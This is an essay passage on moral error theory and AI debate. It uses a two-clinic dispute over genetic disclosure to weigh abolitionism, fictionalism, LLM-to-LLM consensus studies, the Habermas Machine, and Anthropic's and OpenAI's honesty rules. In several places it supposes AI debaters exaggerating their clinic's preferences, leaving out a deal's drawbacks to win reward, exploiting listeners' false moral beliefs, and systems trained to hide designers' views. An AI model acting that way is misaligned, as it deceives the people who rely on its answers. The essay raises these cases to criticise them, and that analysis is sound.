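Even if the clinics' preferences stay as they are, a public verdict could make one policy stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet in a city without talking may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. Similarly, if a judge announces that the clinics should warn relatives, each clinic may expect the other to follow the verdict, which makes following it the best choice. The verdict doesn't have to be true for this to work, but it has to be the same for both clinics. If each clinic held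 its own debate, with judges trained differently by different developers, the clinics might confidently adopt opposite policies and get nothing.

Finally, debate could get a clinic to commit to a policy. If the first clinic announces that it will keep results secret whatever happens, and the second believes it, the second does best by keeping them secret too. The first then gets 3 and the second 2, so the second would prefer to make its own announcement first.

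Moral language can make such announcements more believable, because adopting a policy after calling it wrong is embarrassing. Suppose the embarrassment lowers a clinic's payoff by 3 units. If the first clinic has called warnings wrong, sharing a warning policy is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to it, so it would prefer a mismatch, which is worth 0. That helps it get its way if the second clinic has said nothing. If the second has already called secrecy wrong, neither will give in, and both get 0.

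Nobody can work out from the payoffs which policy is right, because the table would look the same if the clinics were choosing between two incompatible filing systems. The table also leaves out the patient and her sister, who may care more about the result than either clinic does.

### Does moral language make disputes worse?

Abolitionists, who want people to give up moral talk, think the clinics' standoff is typical. Kalf (2023) sets out their reasons in *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)*. Garner thinks that a "moral overlay" inflames disputes and makes compromise difficult. People start with a practical question about what to do, then argue about values instead. Since no moral claim is true, anyone can answer a moral argument with an equal and opposite one, and the argument never has to end. Hinckfuss made the broader charge that societies with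 strong moral concerns tend to be elitist and authoritarian and to resolve conflicts badly, sometimes by war. *Reassessing Morality* reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Joel Marks, who thinks morality makes people angry, arrogant and intransigent. Morris (2024) makes a book-length case for abolitionism in *Moral Damages*.

The psychologists Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) tested part of this in *Moral Conviction*, comparing attitudes that people saw as moral with attitudes that they held just as strongly but didn't see as moral. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, and in one study they sat farther away. In another study, groups had to find a procedure for settling a disagreement. When members disagreed about the issue, those with stronger moral convictions were less cooperative, and their groups had more trouble finding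 a procedure. People who can't agree on the answer to a moral question may therefore also struggle to agree on how to choose one.

These studies measured convictions people already had, so they don't show what effect moral arguments have. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested that effect in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*. In three experiments with 4,756 American adults, people read a moral argument against a technology such as crime surveillance or hiring algorithms, a non-moral argument against it, or a control message. Both kinds of argument were persuasive. The moral arguments also made people less willing to compromise and more likely to see the issue in moral terms, while the non-moral ones made people see it in less moral terms.

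This is the best evidence here for the abolitionists, because the researchers chose which argument each person read. It doesn't show that people would be better off without morality. A clinic whose staff think breaking promises is wrong may be hard to bargain with, but it may also keep a promise when breaking it would benefit the clinic. Svoboda (2015), in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, doubts that people relying only on habits and preferences could settle disputes over scarce resources as well as they do with judgments about fairness.

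University of Nottingham's *Morality what is it good for* (2013) points out that moral talk doesn't always coordinate people. If it did, fewer people would be in prison, which coordinates people by force. The post asks whether there is room for a distinctively moral kind of persuasion between economic bargaining and force. A moral verdict could play that role in the clinics' game, since it might get the clinics to coordinate without a payment or a threat. But a coin toss that both clinics could see would do that too, and would be much less likely to start an argument about whether patients own their genes.

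### A debate without moral terms

The abolitionists' complaint suggests a different kind of debate, in which the systems represent the clinics and don't use moral words. Something like this might work:

1. Each system states what its clinic wants. The first clinic wants patients to keep taking tests, and the second wants relatives to hear about preventable cancers.
2. Each system forecasts what would happen under each policy, and the other looks for mistakes.
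3. Each system makes offers. The second clinic might offer to pay for a counselor at the first clinic if both adopt warnings. If this costs the second clinic 0.5 units and is worth 0.5 to the first, each ends up with 2.5.
4. The judge scores the forecasts, and the clinics decide whether to accept an offer.

A judge can reward accurate forecasts, as in a debate about facts. Offers need a different reward, because both clinics gain from a shared policy. A system rewarded only for beating its opponent might block a deal that was good for both. Designers could reward both systems when the clinics reach a deal, though the systems might then leave out the deal's drawbacks. It would be safer to have a separate pair of systems check the forecasts, and to reward that pair only for accuracy.

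The systems can also exaggerate what their clinics want. If the first system reports that secrecy is worth 10 units to its clinic, the judge can't easily check. An offer is better evidence than a statement, because a clinic willing to give something up for secrecy probably wants it.

Some people will resent the offer itself. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, asked Israelis and Palestinians about possible peace deals. When a deal required people to compromise on something they considered sacred, adding a material benefit increased support for violent opposition to it. That support fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Doctors arguing about medical records are in a much milder conflict, but some of them may also consider confidentiality sacred and might take the offer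 of a counselor as a bribe. The second clinic might do better to start by publicly admitting that its calls to relatives had broken promises the first clinic made to its patients.

### New meanings for moral words

Other error theorists would keep something closer to moral talk. One of Lutz's substitutionists might say "warning is right" to report that she approves of warning relatives. Svoboda proposes revisionary expressivism, which would replace moral beliefs with desire-like attitudes. A doctor would then approve of warnings without believing anything about their moral status. He could express this approval by saying "Hooray for warnings!" or by continuing to say "warning is right" with the same meaning.

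Like people who accept different moral fictions, people who use moral words in these ways may seem to talk past each other. Lutz and Svoboda both answer with the philosopher Charles Stevenson's idea of disagreement in attitude. Someone who wants a war to end and someone who wants it to continue disagree, although neither desire is false. The clinics disagree in the same way: they can't both get the policy they want, so they have something to debate.

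A listener may still misunderstand. In *The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz imagines Steve and Rhonda on a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides. Rhonda can't remember what a rhombus is and calls every such figure a square. When Steve finds a rhombus, he tells her "There's a square." This works because neither cares about the angles. Similarly, if the second clinic's director says "warning is right" and means that she approves of it, the first clinic's director may learn what she is likely to do, which is all he needs. This would work less well if he changed his clinic's policy because he trusted her to know what is really right.

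Are these proposals just abolitionism with a friendlier vocabulary? Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, argues that they are:

1. Abolitionists want people to stop making moral judgments, but don't object to other attitudes in their place.
2. So a proposal to replace moral judgments differs from abolitionism only if the replacements are themselves moral judgments.
3. Error theorists think that a judgment has to ascribe a special non-natural property, one that would give people categorical reasons, to count as moral.
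4. Approval of warnings, and the belief that one approves of them, don't ascribe any such property.
5. So these proposals are kinds of abolitionism.

Jaquet argues that keeping the word "wrong" doesn't set substitutionism apart from abolitionism. An abolitionist could coin the word "rong" and give it the same meaning that a substitutionist gives "wrong". It would be strange if one word were moral and the other weren't just because of their spelling. Jaquet makes an exception for Joyce's fictionalism, because someone who make-believes that an act is wrong is still thinking an ordinary moral thought.

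Kalf replies that abolitionists want to get rid of moral talk because they think it starts fights, which Jaquet overlooks. Most listeners believe in morality and will take "warning is right" in the usual way, whatever the speaker means by it, so abolitionists can't use "right" with a new meaning. Kalf thinks they often can't use non-moral replacements either. If Dennis is urging Anne to give to charity and says that giving "maximizes utility", Anne will reasonably take him to mean that it is morally right, because people nearly always discuss charity in moral terms. Dennis could add that he doesn't want to talk about morality, but Kalf expects few people outside philosophy to understand what he wants to talk about instead.

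Kalf accepts that this reply fails in a society of error theorists, where nobody would hear a moral claim. The reply may also be too pessimistic about our own society. In the experiments on surveillance and hiring, non-moral arguments made people see the issue in less moral terms, which is hard to explain if listeners generally hear such arguments as moral ones. But genetic secrets may be more like charity than like hiring software. Researchers could test this by giving people the clinics' arguments with and without moral words, then asking what compromise they would accept.

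In a debate, whether the audience understands the debaters matters more than whether we call these proposals abolitionism. According to Kalf, some error theorists would welcome being misunderstood, because people who hear "donating is right" as a moral claim may donate. An AI system that talked like this would be exploiting its listeners' false beliefs. If the clinics found out, they would also have less reason to trust its forecasts.

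### When models agree with each other

If two AI systems could argue until they agreed, the clinics could adopt the result. The most detailed evidence on how this would go comes from a study that Sachdeva and van Nuenen first released in October 2025. They collected 3,272 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and kept the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame, mostly in pairs, for up to four rounds. Including later runs with other models, the researchers held more than 30,000 debates.

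When both models in a pair answered at the same time, they agreed on 53% to 66% of the disputes in the first round and 83% to 91% after further rounds. A good deal of this agreement came from one model changing its verdict while the other rarely did. In the 1,000 debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6% and Gemini in 41.2%. Against Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of debates and Claude in 28.2%.

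Which model gave way also depended on the speaking order. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% did. A clinic whose system spoke first might therefore get its way without a better argument, just as a clinic that announced its policy first might.

The researchers also had another model label up to five values in each answer, such as honest communication or empathy. They measured overlap by dividing the number of values two answers shared by the number of distinct values across the two. Overlap rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, but by only 6% to 17% where the models never agreed. The models may have been finding common ground, or a model that adopted its opponent's verdict may have borrowed the opponent's reasons to explain it. The labels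 are also rough, since the labeling model's overlap with a human's labels was only 0.53 on the same measure.

A willingness to compromise doesn't by itself produce agreement. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to give consensus as much weight as correctness. The models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. They seem to have switched to each other's verdicts at the same time.

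Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and they note that newer models, which reason before they answer, may behave differently. But even perfect agreement between models wouldn't mean that people agree. GPT-4.1 loses nothing when it switches to Claude's position on somebody's wedding, while the first clinic loses patients if it gives in and its forecast was right. The clinics also have to carry out the policy, and agreement between two systems gives neither clinic a reason to expect the other to do so. Businesses can already buy simulated focus groups based on debates between models. These may predict what people will say, but predicting that someone will accept a deal doesn't commit them to it.

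Still, the clinics could use the models' agreement as a proposal. If both accepted it publicly, it could become the focal point they lacked.

### Asking the people

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) took a more direct route to human agreement in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups answered questions about British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure went roughly as follows:

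1. Each person wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner.
4. The members criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the system's as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the discussion, people's views had often moved closer together. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

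The Habermas Machine's lead over human mediators is small, but its method suits error theory well because it doesn't have to find a true moral claim. The people in the group decide whether a statement succeeds. The method isn't a debate, though, because no system argues against the draft. That might be a weakness where agreement depends on facts, since a group could endorse a statement that relies on a bad forecast.

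Endorsing the same statement is also easier than adopting the same policy. Both clinics would probably endorse "Doctors should respect patients' wishes and protect their families," but they could still adopt different policies and get 0 each. A mediator would have to ask them to endorse something specific enough to determine whether a doctor should phone the sister.

### What can "fair" mean?

Philosophers who write about AI have also looked for ways to handle disagreement without first finding the moral truth. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of solution. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, largely ignoring the details of what people disagree about. An epistemic solution treats their opinions as evidence of the moral truth. A compromise solution uses their opinions to find an outcome they can accept. Robinson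 assumes there are moral truths, so he thinks it is unclear which kind of solution moral disagreements call for. If error theory is true, opinions can't be evidence of moral truth because there is none, and compromise looks like the natural choice. Robinson recommends compromise for people who merely want different things, such as a couple planning a holiday when one wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel.

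But people who disagree about morality don't always want different things. In Robinson's example, Emma and Fred both want to go on vacation if and only if it is morally permissible. Emma thinks they are obliged to give the money to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't. If they became error theorists, they would first have to work out what they wanted. The clinics' payoffs could change in the same way if their directors want secrecy or warnings partly for moral reasons.

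Robinson quotes a 2020 paper on AI and human values by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that designers of AI systems shouldn't try to identify the true moral theory and build it in. People hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else. Building it in would mean imposing it on those who disagree. Gabriel therefore asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles. One possibility is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps human rights. Another is to ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and a third is to combine their views by something like a vote.

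An error theorist can agree that designers don't need moral truth. But "fair" is usually a moral word too, and so is "reasonable" as Gabriel uses it. If "this procedure is fair" means that people ought to accept it regardless of what they want, error theory implies that no procedure is fair. An error theorist also can't say that imposing values on people is wrong. Designers may have hypothetical reasons not to do it, since people tend to resist principles they had no part in choosing, but a developer powerful enough to ignore the resistance might not.

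The word "fair" can also have non-moral meanings, which a judge could apply. Suppose the clinics have found no side payment they like. They can toss a coin between secrecy and warning, or adopt a mixed policy of warning relatives only about the most dangerous variants. The coin gives them equal chances and an expected value of 2.5 each, though one will end up with 3 and the other with 2. The mixed policy gives them equal results, worth 2.4 to each. People could call either option fair, so the judge's instructions should specify whether the clinics want equal chances or equal results.

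Both arrangements treat the clinics equally, but neither gives the patient or her sister any say. To keep things simple, Robinson assumes that we know whom a decision affects and that all those people get the same weight. The clinics might want to include the patient and her sister because patients who feel ignored will go elsewhere.

"Fair" could also just mean whatever the people involved would call fair. Knowing what they would call fair can be useful, because people are more likely to keep an agreement they think is fair. The clinics hardly need this in the coin toss, since the loser gets 2 by following the result and 0 by defying it, and so will follow it even if it thinks the toss was unfair. But suppose the second clinic could secretly phone relatives and still get the benefits of a shared secrecy policy. Its belief that cheating would be unfair might then be all that stops it, and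 an AI system that won the debate by arguing that nothing is unfair would have removed that belief.

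## Would open debate preserve moral practice?

If the second clinic keeps to a shared policy only because its staff believe that cheating is unfair, that belief is useful to both clinics, although error theorists think it is false. Fictionalists would have the staff replace the belief with make-belief, while conservationists would have them keep it. In either case, watching AI systems argue about what is unfair might lead the staff to doubt that anything is unfair.

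### Moral thinking and self-control

Joyce thinks moral thought is useful largely because people give in to temptation. Suppose a doctor is curious about a neighbor's genetic test, which he could look up in the clinics' shared records. Looking would satisfy him now, but not looking would protect his job and his patients' trust later, and people tend to discount later benefits steeply.

Suppose a benefit of *A* units that is *d* days away feels worth *A*/(1 + *d*). Looking brings 2 units immediately, and not looking brings 10 units nine days later. Ten days before he is next alone with the records, looking feels worth 2/11, or about 0.2, and not looking feels worth 10/20, or 0.5, so he plans not to look. When the day comes, looking feels worth 2 and not looking feels worth 10/10, or 1, so he looks and later regrets it.

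If he believes that looking is wrong, he expects to feel guilty about it. Guilt that subtracts 1.5 units would lower the value of looking to 0.5, and he would leave the record alone. The belief may also stop him from weighing the options at all. Joyce's 2011 article *Moral Fictionalism* lists this among the advantages of moral thinking, along with speed.

Joyce thinks a thought can have some of this effect on people who don't believe it. Jaquet and Naar discuss two of his examples in *Moral Beliefs for the Error Theorist?* A man who wants to stay fit needs to do about fifty sit-ups on most days, but he does better if he tells himself he must do fifty every day. A heavy drinker whose friend has died of alcohol abuse thinks "If I drink, this will happen to me", though on careful reflection he would put the chance at 10%. Each man would reject the useful thought if someone questioned him seriously,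 so by Joyce's definition he only make-believes it.

Joyce doesn't expect make-belief to work as well as belief, but he thinks it is worth having if it provides some of the benefits without added drawbacks. Suppose the doctor make-believes that looking at the neighbor's result is wrong, and this produces guilt worth 0.9 units. Looking would still feel worth 1.1, so he would give in. Guilt of this strength would be enough only against milder temptations, such as one worth 1.5, which it would reduce to 0.6.

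### When the stakes are high

Critics of fictionalism think people need moral thought most when temptation is strong. Isserow (2017), in *What to do when the world doesn't play along*, argues that make-belief is easy to drop at these times, using an example from the philosophers Oddie and Demetriou. An audience watching a play about a quiet evening at home make-believes that the house isn't on fire. If real smoke drifts onto the stage, they stop make-believing this. Isserow also mentions a study in which a woman pretending there was a burglar in the basement dialed 911, but made sure the call wouldn't go through. Someone who make-believes that he has done wrong might likewise stop short of any real sacrifice, such as making amends.

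Cuneo and Christy point out that morality can also demand large sacrifices, and Isserow doubts that a pretence would motivate anyone to make them. Joyce answers that people can commit themselves to the pretence in advance, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. A doctor who has done this doesn't reconsider each time he passes the records room, and ideally he never thinks of looking.

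Isserow quotes Lenman's 2013 reply that the pretence won't help much when the stakes are high unless people remind themselves why they adopted it. But if those reasons are enough to stop the doctor, he didn't need the pretence. Hussain noticed that the sit-ups example has the same problem. The thought "I must do fifty sit-ups" works without being a moral one. The doctor could likewise adopt a rule never to open a record he doesn't need, without pretending that breaking it would be wrong.

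Lenman later turned this into a more general dilemma. If the reasons for pretending are part of the pretence, nobody has a real reason to pretend. If they are real, people can follow a moral code for those reasons without pretending. A fictionalist can answer that people often fail to act on reasons they know they have. The curious doctor has a real reason not to look and looks anyway. He needs the pretence to make him act on that reason, so the fictionalist's answer depends on whether the pretence is strong enough to do that.

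Emotions might make a moral fiction more motivating, since people cry at films about characters who never existed. Isserow answers that people cry largely because they take up a character's point of view, and a moral fiction of duties and rights has no characters. This seems too quick, because the doctor in the records case can imagine how the neighbor would feel if she found out. But he could imagine that without any moral fiction, and then his sympathy would be what stopped him.

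Jaquet and Naar defend Joyce more cautiously. They agree that a man tempted to steal might remind himself that nothing is morally wrong and take the money. That shows only that make-belief can be weak, and they suggest that training might strengthen it. Whether training can do so is an empirical question. The examples of the sit-ups and the drinker make it plausible for habits that mostly affect the person who has them, but neither example involves giving up something important for somebody else.

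### Keeping a belief one thinks is false

Olson expects belief to do better, and thinks error theorists can keep their moral beliefs by attending to error theory only in detached moments. Similarly, someone can know that a politician is lying and still believe her during the speech. Olson also argues that false beliefs can be useful, citing research from 1988 suggesting that people with slightly inflated opinions of themselves tend to be happier and more productive.

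Joyce objects that a false belief usually needs other false beliefs to support it, and that people who tolerate falsehood in one area may become careless in others. Olson replies that people can tolerate falsehood in one area without becoming careless elsewhere. A person might believe in free will because the belief is useful and still be strict about mathematics. Jaquet and Naar accept this reply about carelessness, but they are less sure that an error theorist could avoid the tension between believing that lying is wrong and believing a theory from which it quickly follows that lying isn't wrong.

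They also suspect that Olson has only renamed fictionalism, since he may differ from Joyce only in what he calls the doctor's attitude on the ward. Isserow, who defends a version of conservationism, thinks the difference is real. A woman with excellent evidence that her partner has cheated can't stop believing it just because the belief makes her miserable, whereas people can drop a make-belief when it becomes inconvenient. If this is right, a strongly tempted fictionalist doctor would open the neighbor's record, while a conservationist doctor would be more likely to leave it closed.

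The conservationist still has to keep his moral beliefs while knowing that they are false. Isserow argues that beliefs become active when people attend to certain information. Someone who sees children setting fire to a cat will find it hard not to believe that they are doing wrong, even if she concluded in a seminar that no moral claim is true. Similarly, a solipsist, who thinks that only he exists, presumably finds it hard not to believe that other people exist when he is with friends.

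Decisions that allow time to think are a harder case. Isserow imagines Jane, a conservationist deciding whether to expose her company's wrongdoing at great risk to her career. While weighing the risks, Jane may remember that she believes nothing is morally wrong. Isserow concedes that this could make Jane less reliable than a moral realist in her position, but expects the thought not to sink in while Jane is picturing the victims. That seems plausible if Jane deliberates for an afternoon, but less plausible if she deliberates for months and has a strong interest in finding an excuse.

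### What arguing does to the practice

A debate about the patient's sister also gives people time to think, and it could affect them in opposite ways. One possible effect is to give them practice in moral thinking. Joyce's fictionalist habitually applies moral concepts to practical problems, and Isserow advises conservationists to keep seeking out places where moral beliefs come easily, such as ethics classes and political protests. In the gene case, one system describes a woman who may get a cancer she could have prevented, and the other describes a patient whose doctor betrays her. Staff who listened to both would hear appeals to two norms they share, whichever system won.

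The debate could also make make-believers stop taking morality for granted. Garner thinks that when they disagree about a moral question, they will be tempted to question whether it has an answer, and will then slip into a critical context and reject every moral claim. In Jaquet's everyday example, a vegan argues that eating meat is wrong. After a couple of failed rebuttals, the other person retreats to saying that morality is subjective or that there is no truth about it. Such retreats would presumably be more common among people who had already accepted error theory.

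Jaquet replies that people who shared a moral fiction would seldom disagree about morality. Most of their remaining disputes would clearly be about facts, such as whether torturing a particular prisoner would save lives, and wouldn't tempt anyone to give up the pretence. This reply is reasonable for ordinary conversation but weaker for AI debate, where designers often assign the systems opposite answers. The audience would hear a fluent case for each side even on questions where they all agreed. After twenty such debates, some listeners might conclude that anyone can argue for anything. Designers could reduce this risk by saving debates for questions that actually divide people and by pointing out which disagreements are factual.

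Only some moral debates are critical contexts. A debate over whether it is wrong to tell the sister presupposes that some acts are wrong, which is the very assumption at issue in a debate over whether anything is wrong. Designers can forbid the systems to move from the first question to the second, but they can't stop a listener from doing so.

People can't use make-belief in a critical context, even when it would help them. Isserow imagines a speaker at a seminar on the nature of morality who makes inexcusably sexist remarks. The fictionalists in the room would want to think of the remarks as wrong, but in a seminar they are supposed to reject that thought. Similarly, if a system revealed a patient's name to win a debate about error theory, the fictionalists listening could object that it had broken the rules, but they couldn't consistently condemn it morally until they had left the debate.

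Debates about which moral fiction is useful raise a related problem. In *Reactionary Moral Fictionalism*, Dockstader (2019) reports an argument by Eric Campbell that moral judgments restrain people only while people don't notice that this is the judgments' function. A doctor who has just heard two AI systems compare moral codes as methods of self-control may find it hard to feel bound by any of them. Holding such debates rarely, and away from the wards, would give him time to stop thinking about what he heard, although Dockstader doubts that people clever enough to accept error theory would forget it so easily.

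Debate might also strengthen moral belief. Jaquet and Naar describe Maria, an error theorist who feels guilt and indignation so strongly that she starts to doubt the theory. They see nothing improper in her changing her mind if she has thought it over critically and takes her feelings as evidence. A vivid debate about the sister could have the same effect on a member of the hospital's committee.

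### Does belief in objective morality change behavior?

Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested whether thinking of morality as objective makes people more generous. In the first of two experiments, Durwin raised money near Boston subway stations for a charity that helps poor children. Before describing the charity, he asked some people whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong, wherever a person is from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that no moral question has an absolute right answer. A control group heard neither question. All but one of the people he questioned said yes.

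The question about objective right and wrong doubled the donation rate. The test statistics in the paper correspond to 23 donors among the 46 people who heard it, compared with 11 of 47 in the control group and 11 of 45 among those who heard that there are no absolute answers.

In the second experiment, researchers surveyed 200 people online and analyzed responses from 191. Participants said how much they would consider giving, up to $20, to a charity of their choice, but nobody actually donated. The average was $9.86 after the question about objective morality and $6.17 in the control group, which answered an unrelated question about online studies. It was $7.32 after a question about whether people have to discover their own moral truths, which wasn't clearly different from the control group.

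These results are somewhat reassuring for error theorists who want to be open about their views. People who agreed with a statement against objective morality gave no less than the control group in either experiment. But the statements were closer to relativism than to error theory, which implies that people have no moral truths of their own to discover. Nearly everyone also agreed with whichever statement they saw, so the questions probably changed what people had in mind for a few minutes, not what they believed. Young and Durwin add that the results might differ for controversial causes. Unlike helping poor children, phoning the sister is controversial.

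Durwin knew the hypothesis when he approached people, which could have affected how he asked, but the paper reports that fundraisers who didn't know it got the same basic pattern. The review *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* describes a similar finding by Rai and Holyoak. People prompted to think of morality as objective were less likely to cheat in a lottery, or to say they would be willing to steal, than people prompted to think of it as subjective.

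There is also reason to distrust experiments of this kind. Young and Durwin cite an earlier study in which moral reminders, such as recalling the Ten Commandments, reduced cheating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, 19 laboratories with data from 4,674 participants could not reproduce that result. This suggests that a sentence or two may affect behavior less than small experiments indicate, and the Boston experiment had 138 participants. The failed replication doesn't refute the donation study, in which both questions brought up morality but only the one about objective right and wrong raised donations.

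Even if the effect is real, it may have a drawback. The review cites researchers who argue that treating a moral issue as objective makes people less tolerant of those who disagree about it. The belief that stops the doctor from opening his neighbor's record could therefore make it harder for the two clinics to agree on a policy.

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI debate changes people's motivation to act morally. Experiments on debate have measured correct answers, changes of verdict and wins. A researcher could have one group read a debate about the sister in which both systems assume that some acts are wrong, and a second group read a version in which one system argues that no act is wrong. A third group could read only the medical facts. A week later, everyone could donate part of their payment. The study would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a fall in the share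 of donors from 25% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power.

### Speaking without asserting

A fictionalist who says "telling her is wrong" seems to be lying, since he thinks the sentence is untrue. Joyce answers that a person lies only by asserting something, and that people say many things without asserting them. His article describes Mary, who has given up astrology but jokes with another skeptic that a colleague is cheerful because he is a Sagittarian. Both know she doesn't mean it. In a population of error theorists who all knew that moral talk was a pretence, someone who said "punching babies is wrong" would similarly not be asserting it.

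How much an error theorist misleads people by making moral claims depends on the audience. Joyce imagines David, the only error theorist in a society of believers, who opposes punching babies on non-moral grounds. Asked what he thinks of it, David says it is morally wrong. Joyce admits that this is a lie but considers it harmless, because a full answer would confuse the questioner more. The same answer would be much more misleading if the questioner wanted David's philosophical views. Dockstader reports that Joyce later denied that there can be a lone fictionalist. A speaker can't stop his words from being assertions merely by deciding to, and if he winked to show he was pretending, the pretence would lose its effect on him.

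An AI debater with an assigned side is in a better position than David, because the audience knows the system would have argued the opposite if the designers had asked, and so doesn't take its speeches as statements of belief. This holds even though models in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues argued more persuasively for what they believed.

But an audience that knows the sides were assigned might still think one of them must be right. People at a trial know that a defense lawyer may privately think her client is guilty, and they still expect the question of guilt to have an answer. To share in a moral pretence, the audience would also have to know that the people running the debate think no moral claim is true.

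The verdict needs more careful wording than the speeches because nobody assigns the judge a side. When the judge announces that telling the sister would be wrong, the doctor will take it to be asserting this. Adding "according to the hospital's code" solves the problem if he understands that the judge is reporting the code's rule without endorsing it.

### Disclosure, silence and deception

Designers who accept error theory could tell users so, stay silent about it, or present moral verdicts as true. If they tell users, they should not say that experts have shown morality to be false, because few philosophers accept error theory and the claim would mislead people. They could say more accurately that they think no moral claim is true, that most philosophers disagree, and that the judge applies the hospital's code. Designers who are undecided about error theory could say so instead.

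The timing of the notice also matters. A sentence in the terms of use would leave most staff uninformed, and their conversations with the system would resemble David's. But a reminder before every verdict would keep them in a critical context and might weaken any help the pretence gives with self-control. A compromise would be to explain the system's approach once, when staff first use it, and to answer honestly whenever someone asks in earnest. Designers could check whether this worked by asking staff a month later what they think "wrong" means in a verdict.

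Dockstader defends a "reactionary" fictionalism in which the error theorist privately gives up moral belief, avoids moral conversation, and doesn't try to convert anyone. When keeping quiet would make him look cold or even psychopathic, he says what people expect and changes the subject. Dockstader recommends this for the error theorist's own peace of mind, since moral thinking often involves guilt, anger and resentment. He also thinks it is less demanding than Joyce's pretence, because moral talk comes up less often than philosophers suppose.

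Dockstader denies that the reactionary fictionalist lies, arguing that the fictionalist only pretends to assert. This is hard to accept, because Dockstader also says that everyone will assume the speaker is sincere, and the pretence protects the speaker only because they do. By Joyce's later standard, the speaker is a lone fictionalist whose words are assertions. Dockstader might still excuse them as harmless, as Joyce excuses David's.

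Part of the proposal would suit an AI debater, which could talk about the sister's risk and the hospital's promises and use moral words only if someone asked a moral question. But answering yes to such a question to avoid an awkward discussion would not suit it. A doctor who asks whether he would be doing wrong is relying on the answer to decide what to do, unlike an acquaintance making conversation. An AI system that said yes for that reason would be protecting its developer's reputation at the doctor's expense.

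The remaining policy, which philosophers call propagandism, is to present moral claims as true and hide the designers' doubts. Dockstader distinguishes it from conservationism, whose defenders are willing to tell people about error theory in reflective settings. Propagandism might preserve the most moral motivation for as long as it worked. But Isserow warns that people could encounter the arguments for error theory at any time, and that preventing this would mean avoiding philosophical discussion or even removing books. Any user could also ask an AI system whether anything is really wrong, so a developer would have to train its systems to avoid or mishandle the question.

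Garner thinks even Joyce's fictionalism would promote "a culture of deception". The charge seems unfair to a group whose members all know about the pretence, but fair to a hospital that lets its staff mistake pretended verdicts for real ones. If useful moral beliefs depend on such a hospital keeping its secret, they could collapse when somebody leaks a design document. Staff who had made sacrifices to follow the verdicts would have particular reason to be angry.

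### What developers' rules say

AI developers' published rules already restrict these choices. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to tell even white lies, so a Claude model that accepted error theory couldn't answer as David does. But the constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions. Claude isn't lying when it argues a side at a user's request, so it could debate an assigned side. Nor is it lying when it answers within a framework whose assumptions are clear from the context, so as a judge it could report what the hospital's code implies, as long as the doctor knows it is doing that.

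The constitution doesn't settle whether any moral claim is true. Anthropic uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to involve, and allows that ethics may be systematically confused, which is close to what error theorists believe. It hopes that Claude can try to be good without resolving this first, as most people do. A model that did so could sincerely tell the doctor that breaking a promise is wrong and, if he asked, also say that philosophers disagree about whether such claims are ever true.

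OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also tells them by default not to lie. It says a model can mislead a user by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. By that standard, the system can stay silent about error theory if the doctor asks only what the hospital's code says about calling the sister. But if he asks whether calling her would really be wrong, he can't understand the answer without hearing that the system's designers are error theorists.
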